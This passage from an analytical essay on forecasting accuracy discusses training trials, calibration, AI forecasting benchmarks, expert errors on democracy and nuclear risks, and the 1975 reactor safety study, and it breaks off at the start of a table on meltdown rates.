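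Dropouts can bias a trial like this, especially if training drives away people who find it tedious. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that only 7% of participants dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second. But Chang and colleagues also excluded everyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer. In the first year, trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so this rule probably removed more of them, and those who remained may have been unusually keen. Training still helped in the 2014 analysis, which is reassuring because that analysis covers nearly all of the 1,593 people who began the first year in the groups it compared.

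Results from later years are also harder to interpret because returning forecasters usually stayed in the same group, so by the third year many of those compared had chosen to come back. Comparing only new recruits avoids this problem. Training improved their scores by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. None of these differences is conclusive alone, since the groups were small, but if training did nothing, three results this strong in the same direction would occur less than 1% of the time.

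The benefit lasted for the eight to ten months of a tournament year, with trained forecasters ahead at the start and at the end. But they could reread the material, and the course was repeated the next year, so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit of a single hour of training would last without a reminder.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports another randomised trial, which gives some independent support for training. Some forecasters received about 30 minutes of training, while others read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. This is a fairer comparison than giving the control group nothing, because both groups spent time thinking about forecasting. The two groups did equally well beforehand, but afterwards the trained group was ahead by 0.56 standard deviations, which would put the average trained forecaster above about 71% of the untrained.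 The gaps in the Good Judgment Project were similar, between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations.

### What teamwork, ability and effort added

Teamwork helped more than training did. Mellers and colleagues compared scores at different stages of each question's life in the second year:

| Forecasters in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
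| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people who worked alone closed about 15% of the gap between the untrained score and the superforecasters' score. People in teams closed 35% of it without training and 55% with training. Team members shared news articles and argued over each other's reasons. They had also learned how to criticise constructively, so the comparison is with well-run teams, not groups in general.

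Training helped less when people were already in teams. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, and there was no difference in the last week. The overall effect of training that year was statistically clear only in the middle period. The timing matters for disaster warnings because an early forecast leaves more time to act.

The 2015 analysis compares these effects with those of ability and effort. Accuracy correlated at 0.17 with training, 0.22 with intelligence test scores, 0.22 with political knowledge and 0.30 with teamwork, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these correlations shows that training accounts for only about 3% of the differences in accuracy between people, and teamwork for about 9%. In most years, training helped clever people no more and no less than others.

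Accuracy correlated most strongly (0.49) with how often forecasters updated their answers. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, and ordinary team members made 1.6. Part of the advantage of updating is automatic, because people know more about a question when they return to it later. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, updating no longer correlated with accuracy, but training, ability and teamwork still correlated strongly with it.

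Training can't have helped only by making people try harder, although trained forecasters also updated their forecasts somewhat more often. Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit from training after allowing for the timing and number of forecasts, and in the fourth year the trained group reported working slightly fewer hours a week than the untrained group (3.7 against 4.1).

Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. Untrained forecasters who returned for the second year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did worse than newcomers. But intelligence test scores predicted accuracy less well on the last 50 questions than on the first 50, so sustained practice may have helped some people catch up.

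### Calibration and the weather forecasters

Psychologists were training people in calibration decades before the tournament. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published two experiments in which people answered questions, said how sure they were of each answer and then saw how their confidence compared with their results. In the first experiment, people completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each. They improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment used only three sessions and worked about as well. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

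Such exercises are easy to turn into software. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a calibration game to train its staff and later opened it to the public, according to its *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. The Good Judgment Project's training also improved calibration. Forecasters were overconfident on average, but those who had been trained were less so.

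Weather forecasters are the best example of well-calibrated professionals. The US weather service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied these forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and found that the stated probabilities were close to how often it rained. The forecasts were much better calibrated than those Brier tabulated in 1950.

Meteorologists learn within a day or so whether it rained, and then they forecast again. Suppose a forecaster says 10% on days when the true chance of rain is 20%. Over a hundred such days, the chance of ten or fewer rainy days is less than 1%, so the mistake is hard to overlook. Mellers and colleagues note that expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get quick, clear results, are well calibrated too. By contrast, someone who correctly estimates an annual risk at 1% would wait a century, on average, for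 a single event.

A Dutch experiment in the early 1980s supports this explanation. Forecasters with little practice at giving probabilities for wind, visibility and rain set them too high in the first year. After they received feedback on those forecasts, their second year was better calibrated. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so experience alone might account for some of the change. Weather forecasters also have good physical models, which feedback can't supply to someone forecasting a war.

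Doctors seem to be much worse at some judgements of this kind. In a 1981 study of patients with coughs, when doctors put the chance of pneumonia at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had it. This may be partly because doctors often don't learn what became of a patient they sent home. But they may also have given high numbers because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating someone who doesn't have it, and feedback wouldn't change that.

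Even meteorologists find it difficult to forecast extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes ways to check whether forecasts of extreme outcomes are reliable. It notes that there were not yet methods for correcting these forecasts, largely because statisticians lacked the tools to judge the results.

### Structured techniques for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have their own methods of improving judgement, which they taught for years with little testing. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from settling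 on a favourite explanation and looking only for evidence that supports it.

In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. Both groups judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from numerical evidence, so the researchers could calculate the right answers. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less likely to add up to 100%. The researchers cut the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts.

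In a related experiment published in 2019, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. Several of those who had learned it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made judgements more inconsistent. In a 2008 experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced this bias, but only in people who had never worked as analysts.

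The grid itself may be part of the problem. Suppose a piece of evidence is 90% likely if one explanation is true and 30% likely if another is. An analyst might fairly mark it as consistent with both, although it favours the first by three to one. The method also has no step for base rates, which were the most useful item in CHAMPS KNOW. These were small experiments with artificial tasks, and a written list of alternatives might help more in a real investigation. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a technique works because professionals use it.

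The scenario course in the tournament's first year did better, although it resembled the agencies' training. Among people who worked alone, it did as well as the probability course. Across all groups in the 2014 analysis by Mellers and colleagues, people who took the scenario course did better than those with no training but worse than those who took the probability course.

### From everyday questions to one in a thousand

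Most of the evidence for training comes from average Brier scores, which show almost nothing about how well forecasters judge very small probabilities. If an event has a 30% chance and an untrained forecaster says 45%, correcting the mistake would improve the expected score from 0.465 to 0.42, or by about 10%, which is roughly what the course achieved. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the forecaster says 1 in 100, correcting that tenfold exaggeration would improve the expected score by only 0.00016, nearly 280 times less than in the first case.

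If ten questions out of a hundred were of this second kind, a course that corrected all ten forecasts would change the average score by about 0.000016, which is far too little to notice. A course that made those ten forecasts ten times too high would be just as hard to detect. The 6% to 11% gain is therefore compatible with training that improves forecasts of remote risks, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

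More questions about rare events would help to distinguish estimates of 1 in 100 from estimates of 1 in 1,000, but a tournament year had only 100 to 150 questions in total. That is too few to separate the two reliably, even if every question concerned a remote risk. Mellers and colleagues also grouped forecasts into bands several percentage points wide when they measured calibration, so both estimates fell in the same band.

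The forecasters were well calibrated overall, but their record was worst at the extremes, where they were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. In the last fifth, they were right about 90% of the time.

Correcting overconfidence on ordinary questions could also make forecasts near 0% or 100% worse. A crude rule that moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards 50% would turn 90% into 86%, which might be an improvement for an overconfident forecaster. But it would turn 0.1% into 5.1%, about 50 times the original figure. Good advice for remote risks has to teach people to think in ratios, and there is little sign that they learn this from questions where the important differences are a few percentage points.

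Training can also make forecasters score worse when an unlikely event happens. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where higher is worse. Those scores are equivalent to forecasts of roughly 15% and 19%. One question can't show that training makes people complacent, and it was sensible to lower the forecast as time ran out. But the example shows how a habit that improves forecasters' average scores can worsen their score when a rare event happens.

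The 2022 tournament on long-term risks offers little help in choosing whom to believe about extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Picking the more accurate forecasters would not have favoured either the worried or the unworried. The tournament also did not test the effect of training.

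No published trial appears to have tested whether training helps people tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. The Good Judgment Project also doesn't show whether professional qualifications in risk assessment help. Almost two-thirds of its first volunteers had some postgraduate education, but neither Chang and colleagues nor Mellers and colleagues compared people with and without qualifications in risk assessment. An hour online is very little formal risk training, so its success is weak evidence about the value of a degree or a professional certificate.

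Training might still help indirectly if forecasters break a catastrophe into steps, much as engineers do when they estimate the risk of accidents. Suppose a disaster requires four events in a row, each with a 30% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all four is about 0.8%. A forecaster who estimates 45% for each step will get about 4%, which is five times too high. A course that corrected the 15-point error in each step would also correct the final answer, and forecasters can get feedback on some of the steps, such as a border clash or a failed negotiation. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the forecaster having listed every important route to disaster, and no tournament has tested it yet.

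### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may help forecasters more than a one-hour course does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports results from a benchmark in which AI systems and people forecast future events. Half the questions are about data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to score ahead of them on the market questions.

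Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Teamwork and updating were associated with better accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so the round did not show superforecasting at its best. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

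Another complaint is that AI systems might just copy the market price, which appeared with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entries and found that 442 did worse than they would have by repeating that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing they could beat it. Neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of entries, though both look fairly convincing if tested alone, and others had singled out these two in advance.

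Results from the forecasting site Metaculus favour people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of the site's own research, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. They were still ahead of individual AI models in May 2026, but the models were improving steadily by then, and systems with added research tools did better than the models alone. From the evidence, people and AI seem roughly equal on short-term questions.

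ForecastBench includes unlikely events. Dominus found that half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But he grouped them all together, and the benchmark's scoring is based on the Brier score, so it is also poor at separating 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. Some builders also stop their bots from giving extreme forecasts. In a Metaculus survey, 38% of the winning builders did so, and those who did tended to score better. A bot with a minimum forecast of 1% can't report a risk of 1 in 1,000, even when there is good evidence for one.

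In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander argues that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but he concedes that there is less evidence about long-term and "truly weird" events. He asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. Their agreement doesn't show that he was wrong, because systems that draw on similar models and the same websites could easily make the same mistake.

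## Which way the errors run when forecasts are scored

Simon and Mueller think experts exaggerate danger, while Perrow and Clarke think disasters surprise experts. Researchers can test both claims by recording probability forecasts and later checking whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They have done this mostly for political events, over periods from a few weeks to 25 years.

### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

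The best-known study is Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts in a project that ran for almost 20 years. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, says each question had three possible outcomes, such as low, middling or high economic growth, and the expert divided ten points among them. The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. On average, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

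Many people took this to mean that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the book had never shown that. The experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates, but they struggled against a rule that assumes leaders, policies and economies will change as often as they did in the past. The book also had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile.

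Overconfidence can give experts a poor score even when they know something. Suppose an expert can pick the right outcome out of three 60% of the time. If she gives her favourite 60% and the others 20% each, her average Brier score is 0.56 on the original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better. Giving all three outcomes equal odds would score 0.67. If she always gives her favourite 100%, she scores 0.80, which is worse than equal odds. Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Events they thought impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" didn't happen.

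Tetlock found that optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate, so his book supports neither the view that experts exaggerate disaster nor the view that they miss it. How people thought mattered more. "Foxes", who draw on many small ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. A hedgehog's big idea can be that civilisation is about to collapse or that markets will solve everything, so this style of thinking helps explain large errors but doesn't predict their direction.

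### Nuclear powers and borders after 25 years

Tetlock also asked a few people for much longer forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. Both times he asked which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock and colleagues had picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

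These are the average 25-year forecasts:

| Forecasters | Changes that happened | Changes that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists, on nuclear weapons | 72% | 9% |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 52% | 13% |
| Border specialists, on borders | 37% | 14% |
| Others, on borders | 41% | 14% |

Everyone gave higher chances to changes that happened than to changes that didn't, which is impressive for forecasts that looked so far ahead. Nuclear specialists were clearly better than other people at telling the two apart, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. A sceptic could reply that the nuclear specialists were lucky in the period they had to forecast.

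The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Within 25 years, 12% of the candidates became declared nuclear powers, and the average forecast was six percentage points too high. They underestimated border changes. About 10% of the borders changed within five years and 23% within 25, and the average forecast was three points too low for both periods.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, since a more dangerous world makes their work seem more important. Nuclear specialists did tend to exaggerate over 25 years, but less than non-specialists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. For nuclear changes that did happen, specialists gave less than a 50% chance in about a quarter of their forecasts, and non-specialists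 in about two-fifths. For border changes that happened, both groups gave less than a 50% chance in more than half of their forecasts.

These results come from very few people and even fewer events. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, including 15 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. They answered the nuclear questions at about one country a minute. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every change in nuclear status, and the same forecasts are counted at several time horizons, so the gap between 23% and 45% is less reliable than it looks. Tetlock also didn't ask about borders in 1988, three years before the Soviet Union broke up. If he had, the underestimate would probably have been larger.

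The answer scale may explain part of the error on borders. It had no step between zero and 10%, and Tetlock told forecasters to round down if they thought the chance was closer to zero. About two-thirds of all answers were zero. If the people who gave them meant about 3%, the true average forecast was two percentage points higher than the recorded one. That would remove most of the underestimate for borders and increase the overestimate for nuclear weapons. So the evidence that these forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons is stronger than the evidence that they underestimated border change.

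### What a nuclear war would have done to the scores

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. However, the gap between the 25-year forecasts could easily be due to chance, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six if the two groups held the same views.

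Tetlock and colleagues then worked out what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had happened. The table gives average scores over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts, and lower is better:

| | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log, specialists | Log, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war in 1997–2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
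| Nuclear war in 2007–2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The specialists' lead on this question tells us little about their judgement, because one war would have put them behind. The group that gives an event the lower chance always scores worse if the event occurs, so this possible reversal doesn't show that the specialists were wrong or that a war nearly happened.

The specialists' lead in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons was much more robust. Tetlock and his coauthors asked colleagues which alternative histories since 1997 had been at least moderately plausible, and only an Iranian bomb qualified. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired one, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. It shrank but did not disappear when they imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired nuclear weapons.

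In 1997, nuclear specialists were less worried than the people Tetlock compared them with, at least about the next 25 years. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, specialists were more worried than superforecasters but less so than the public. Whether nuclear experts seem alarmist therefore depends partly on the comparison group.

### Political scientists on American democracy

The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that has surveyed colleagues about American democracy since 2017 and also asks them to estimate the chance of particular events. Little worked with the group on *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, which compares those forecasts with what happened for 69 events that would be bad for democracy, such as election disputes in which more than ten people die. The average forecast was about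 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

Andrew Little and a colleague had already argued that the apparent global decline of democracy may partly reflect experts becoming more pessimistic, so this result suited him. But Bright Line Watch co-published the analysis, even though it makes the group's own panel look bad.

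The experts were much better at ranking the events than at putting numbers on them. This becomes clear from the median forecast for each event (the figures in the middle row follow by subtraction):

| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

When the typical expert was confident that something bad would happen, it usually did. Experts exaggerated mostly when the typical expert thought an event more likely than not but wasn't confident, because those events almost never happened. The only event that happened despite a median forecast below 50% was the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter.

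Little therefore tried to correct the forecasts. He first replaced the individual answers for each event with their median, which reduced the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.17. He then fitted a smooth curve showing how often events with a given median had happened, and used it to convert each median into a new probability, which reduced the error to 0.10. Someone who gave every event 50% would have scored 0.25. A better benchmark is someone who knew in advance that 22% of the events would happen and gave each of them 22%. That person would have scored 0.17, which is better than the individual experts, about the same as the uncorrected median, and much worse than the corrected median.

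But Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events that he used to measure the improvement. A flexible curve nearly always fits the data it came from better than new data, so the real gain is probably smaller. The 69 events are also far from independent. Many in the October 2024 survey depended on the election being disputed, and Donald Trump won clearly enough that his supporters had nothing to dispute. If he had narrowly lost, more of those events would probably have happened.

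The errors may not have come from pessimism, because someone who has no idea whether an event will happen may just say 50%. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and four experts in five say so while the fifth says 50%. The average forecast is then 14%, nearly three times too high, even though no one was especially pessimistic. For an event with an 80% chance, the same habit would make the average too low. One way to check is to see whether experts also overestimate the chance of good or neutral events, but Bright Line Watch had asked about only nine neutral ones, too few to analyse.

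Other results do point to pessimism. Events that individual experts rated more than 90% likely happened only 61% of the time, and people who have no idea what will happen don't answer 90%. The experts who rated American democracy lowest also overestimated probabilities the most, and their forecasts were only slightly better than assigning every event 50%. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate group, but their forecasts were still almost 20 percentage points too high. People who had answered ten or more surveys did better than those who had answered one or two. Practice may have helped, or better-informed people may have been more likely to keep answering.

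### Testing the correction in Trump's second term

The correction has since faced new events. In February 2025 Bright Line Watch put the same questions to 520 political scientists and to forecasters on Metaculus, who compete for prizes. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) reports wide gaps between their medians for events in 2025:

| Event | Political scientists | Metaculus |
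|---|---|---|
| Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat | 67% | 40% |
| Trump invokes the Insurrection Act | 51% | 20% |
| A chamber of Congress votes to exempt an agency from the freedom of information law | 50% | 15% |
| Trump adjourns Congress | 40% | 8% |

Trump neither invoked the Insurrection Act nor adjourned Congress that year, so Metaculus was more accurate on both questions. Once corrected for pessimism, the political scientists' forecasts were close to those on Metaculus, with a correlation of 0.66.

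But the correction seems to have made some forecasts worse. It left the political scientists' probabilities well below Metaculus's on whether the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as head of the FBI and whether either chamber would pass new rules on voting. The Senate confirmed Patel within weeks, and in April the House passed a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. Both were ordinary business for a party that controlled Congress, and a correction based on feared breaches of democratic norms may not suit such events.

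The experts also seem to have been too gloomy about their own future opinions. In February 2025 they rated American democracy at 55 out of 100 and expected the rating to fall to 47 by 2027. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that it dipped to 53 in April 2025 but had risen to 60 by July 2026. Metaculus forecasters were the gloomier group this time and expected the experts' rating to be down to 51 by the end of 2026.

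Since December 2025, Metaculus and Bright Line Watch have also run questions on threats to democracy, each covering a two-year period. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events they were tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened. The five that forecasters had thought most likely all happened, but so did two that they had given only 13% and 7%. The 7% was for a senior military leader joining an election campaign or taking a civilian executive post. A former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress in January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty. The Metaculus forecasters hadn't noticed, so their error came from missing past news rather than from complacency about the future. Two AI forecasting systems had picked up the filing and gave the event 99% and 100%.

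A commenter on the announcement of Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) objected that left-wing academics had listed things they feared from Trump and left out questions that might embarrass Democrats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* also names the choice of questions as a possible source of bias. A one-sided list would make the index a poor measure of the state of democracy, but it matters less for testing forecasters, who can give a far-fetched event 1%. Still, a list of far-fetched events affects which errors forecasters can make, because a forecast for an event with a 2% chance can be far too high but at most two points too low.

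### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some accounts swap the two numbers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because they wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the future could change each other's minds.

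On the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could easily be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

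Even so, the typical participant did no better than a rule predicting that nothing would change, or one predicting that existing trends would continue. The median forecast did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The rules are a fair test of ordinary accuracy but useless for warning of sudden changes. A rule that nothing will change would have been right about a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine every year until 2022, and wrong that year, when it mattered most. The comparison still suggests that many participants expected more change than there was.

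They certainly did with climate technology:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Companies often announce plants that they then build late or not at all, and experts who follow the industry may have taken those plans too seriously. Both forecasts were too optimistic, and anyone who relied on them would have underestimated how hard it will be to limit climate change. On AI, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress.

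### Intelligence analysts and election forecasters

Some professionals have a good record. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Analysts had written these forecasts for policymakers as part of their normal work, so the study is a better test of professional judgement than a hurried survey. The forecasts had very good calibration and resolution, and senior analysts had better resolution than junior ones.

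Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their forecasts were too close to 50%, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. An underconfident analyst might say 75% for events that happen 90% of the time and 25% for events that happen 10% of the time. This understates likely dangers and overstates unlikely ones, so a critic could find complacency or alarmism in the same reports. Mandel and Barnes improved the forecasts by moving them away from 50%. The same adjustment would have worsened the forecasts of the overconfident experts in Tetlock's book.

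The study refutes the idea that political experts can't forecast, even though the analysts largely chose what to forecast and some of their forecasts were easy. Few, if any, of the forecasts can have been about events as rare as a nuclear war.

People who rate candidates' chances in American elections also seem to do well. Grossmann (2026), in *How well can we predict elections?*, discusses Michael Franz's finding that ratings going back to the 1960s were surprisingly good, even before the raters had modern tools. Elections happen every two years and have a clear result, so these forecasters get the kind of feedback that helps meteorologists.

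### How the errors differ by type of question

Experts have tended to overestimate the probability of specific bad events that would break established norms or treaties. The political scientists did this with threats to American democracy, and the respondents to Lugar's survey did it with the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock's forecasters also did so, but by much less, and his nuclear specialists overestimated least.

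Forecasters have more often underestimated change when predicting how long a fairly stable situation would last. Economists missed nearly all recessions a year ahead, and Tetlock's forecasters slightly underestimated the probability of new borders. Neither case proves that people believed such changes were less likely than they really were, because the economists gave no probabilities and many of Tetlock's forecasters had to round theirs down to zero.

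The direction of forecasting errors has varied by technology and by epidemic. Experts overestimated deaths from Ebola in 2014 and underestimated deaths from COVID-19 in 2020.

Scored forecasts provide the least evidence about very unlikely events. The closest evidence comes from the individual forecasts below 10% in the Bright Line Watch surveys. These forecasts averaged 5%, and the events happened about 3% of the time. Forecasters therefore overestimated these chances slightly, by far fewer percentage points than in the middle of the scale. However, the forecasts were about political events within a year or two, not catastrophes.

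No single correction therefore suits every expert forecast. Tetlock's forecasters gave the borders on his list an average chance of about 20% of changing within 25 years, and 23% of them changed. Halving that estimate, as the Bright Line Watch result might suggest, would have lowered it to 10% and made it less accurate.

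## The record of formal risk analysis

Political forecasters usually put one probability on a whole event, while engineers who study accidents tend to calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Few reactors have ever melted down, but plant operators have seen many pumps fail to start, so analysts can estimate the chance of an accident by combining how often pumps, valves and people fail. These analysts have far more formal training in risk than an hour of online instruction provides, and some of their estimates are now 50 years old.

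### How the calculation works

An analyst can use a diagram called an event tree to trace what might follow from a fault. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe leaks about once in 100 years. An emergency pump should then start, and if it doesn't, a second pump should. Each pump fails one time in 100.

| Leak | First pump | Second pump | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | works (0.99) | not needed | core stays cool | 0.0099 |
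| 0.01 | fails (0.01) | works (0.99) | core stays cool | 0.000099 |
| 0.01 | fails (0.01) | fails (0.01) | core melts | 0.000001 |

An analyst can take a pump's failure rate from maintenance records. If there are none, the analyst can draw a fault tree for the pump and calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. A full study uses such rates to estimate the frequencies of thousands of accident sequences, then adds up the frequencies of those that end in a melted core.

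Multiplying the three numbers in the last row gives one in a million, which is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If both pumps are in the same basement, and one leak in 1,000 floods it, the chance that both fail after a leak is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. The risk of a melted core is then about 1 in 91,000 a year, 11 times the first answer. Adding a third pump in the same basement would lower the risk only to about 1 in 100,000, rather than the one in 100 million expected if the pumps failed independently, because the flood would disable all three. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 flooded nearly all the backup generators.

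### The 1975 reactor study and its reviewers

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, though the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1970s the government paid for a formal calculation, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across 100 reactors.

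The study's summary made the danger to the public sound tiny by stating that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. That comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out deaths from cancer years later. The study gave its accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study honest and its method sound. They could not say whether its probabilities were too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. It did not allow enough for failures with a shared cause, which made the risk look too small, and it left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which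 made the risk look too large. The reviewers were sure, though, that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both problems. It knocked out safety systems that were meant to be independent, and the staff saved the reactor by improvising. The study's team then tried to calculate how close the plant had come to a meltdown. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air, but the team treated that time as random, which gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

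One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such calculation could justify much confidence that a risk was far below the limit set by experience. Large commercial reactors had by then run for a combined total of about 300 years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only risks above about 1% per reactor per year, and the study's estimate was 200 times lower.

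The NRC accepted the review and told its staff to use the method with caution. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. American plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in that time was around 2%.

### Which meltdowns to count

The record since then gives quite different rates, depending on which accidents and reactors go into the count:

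| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
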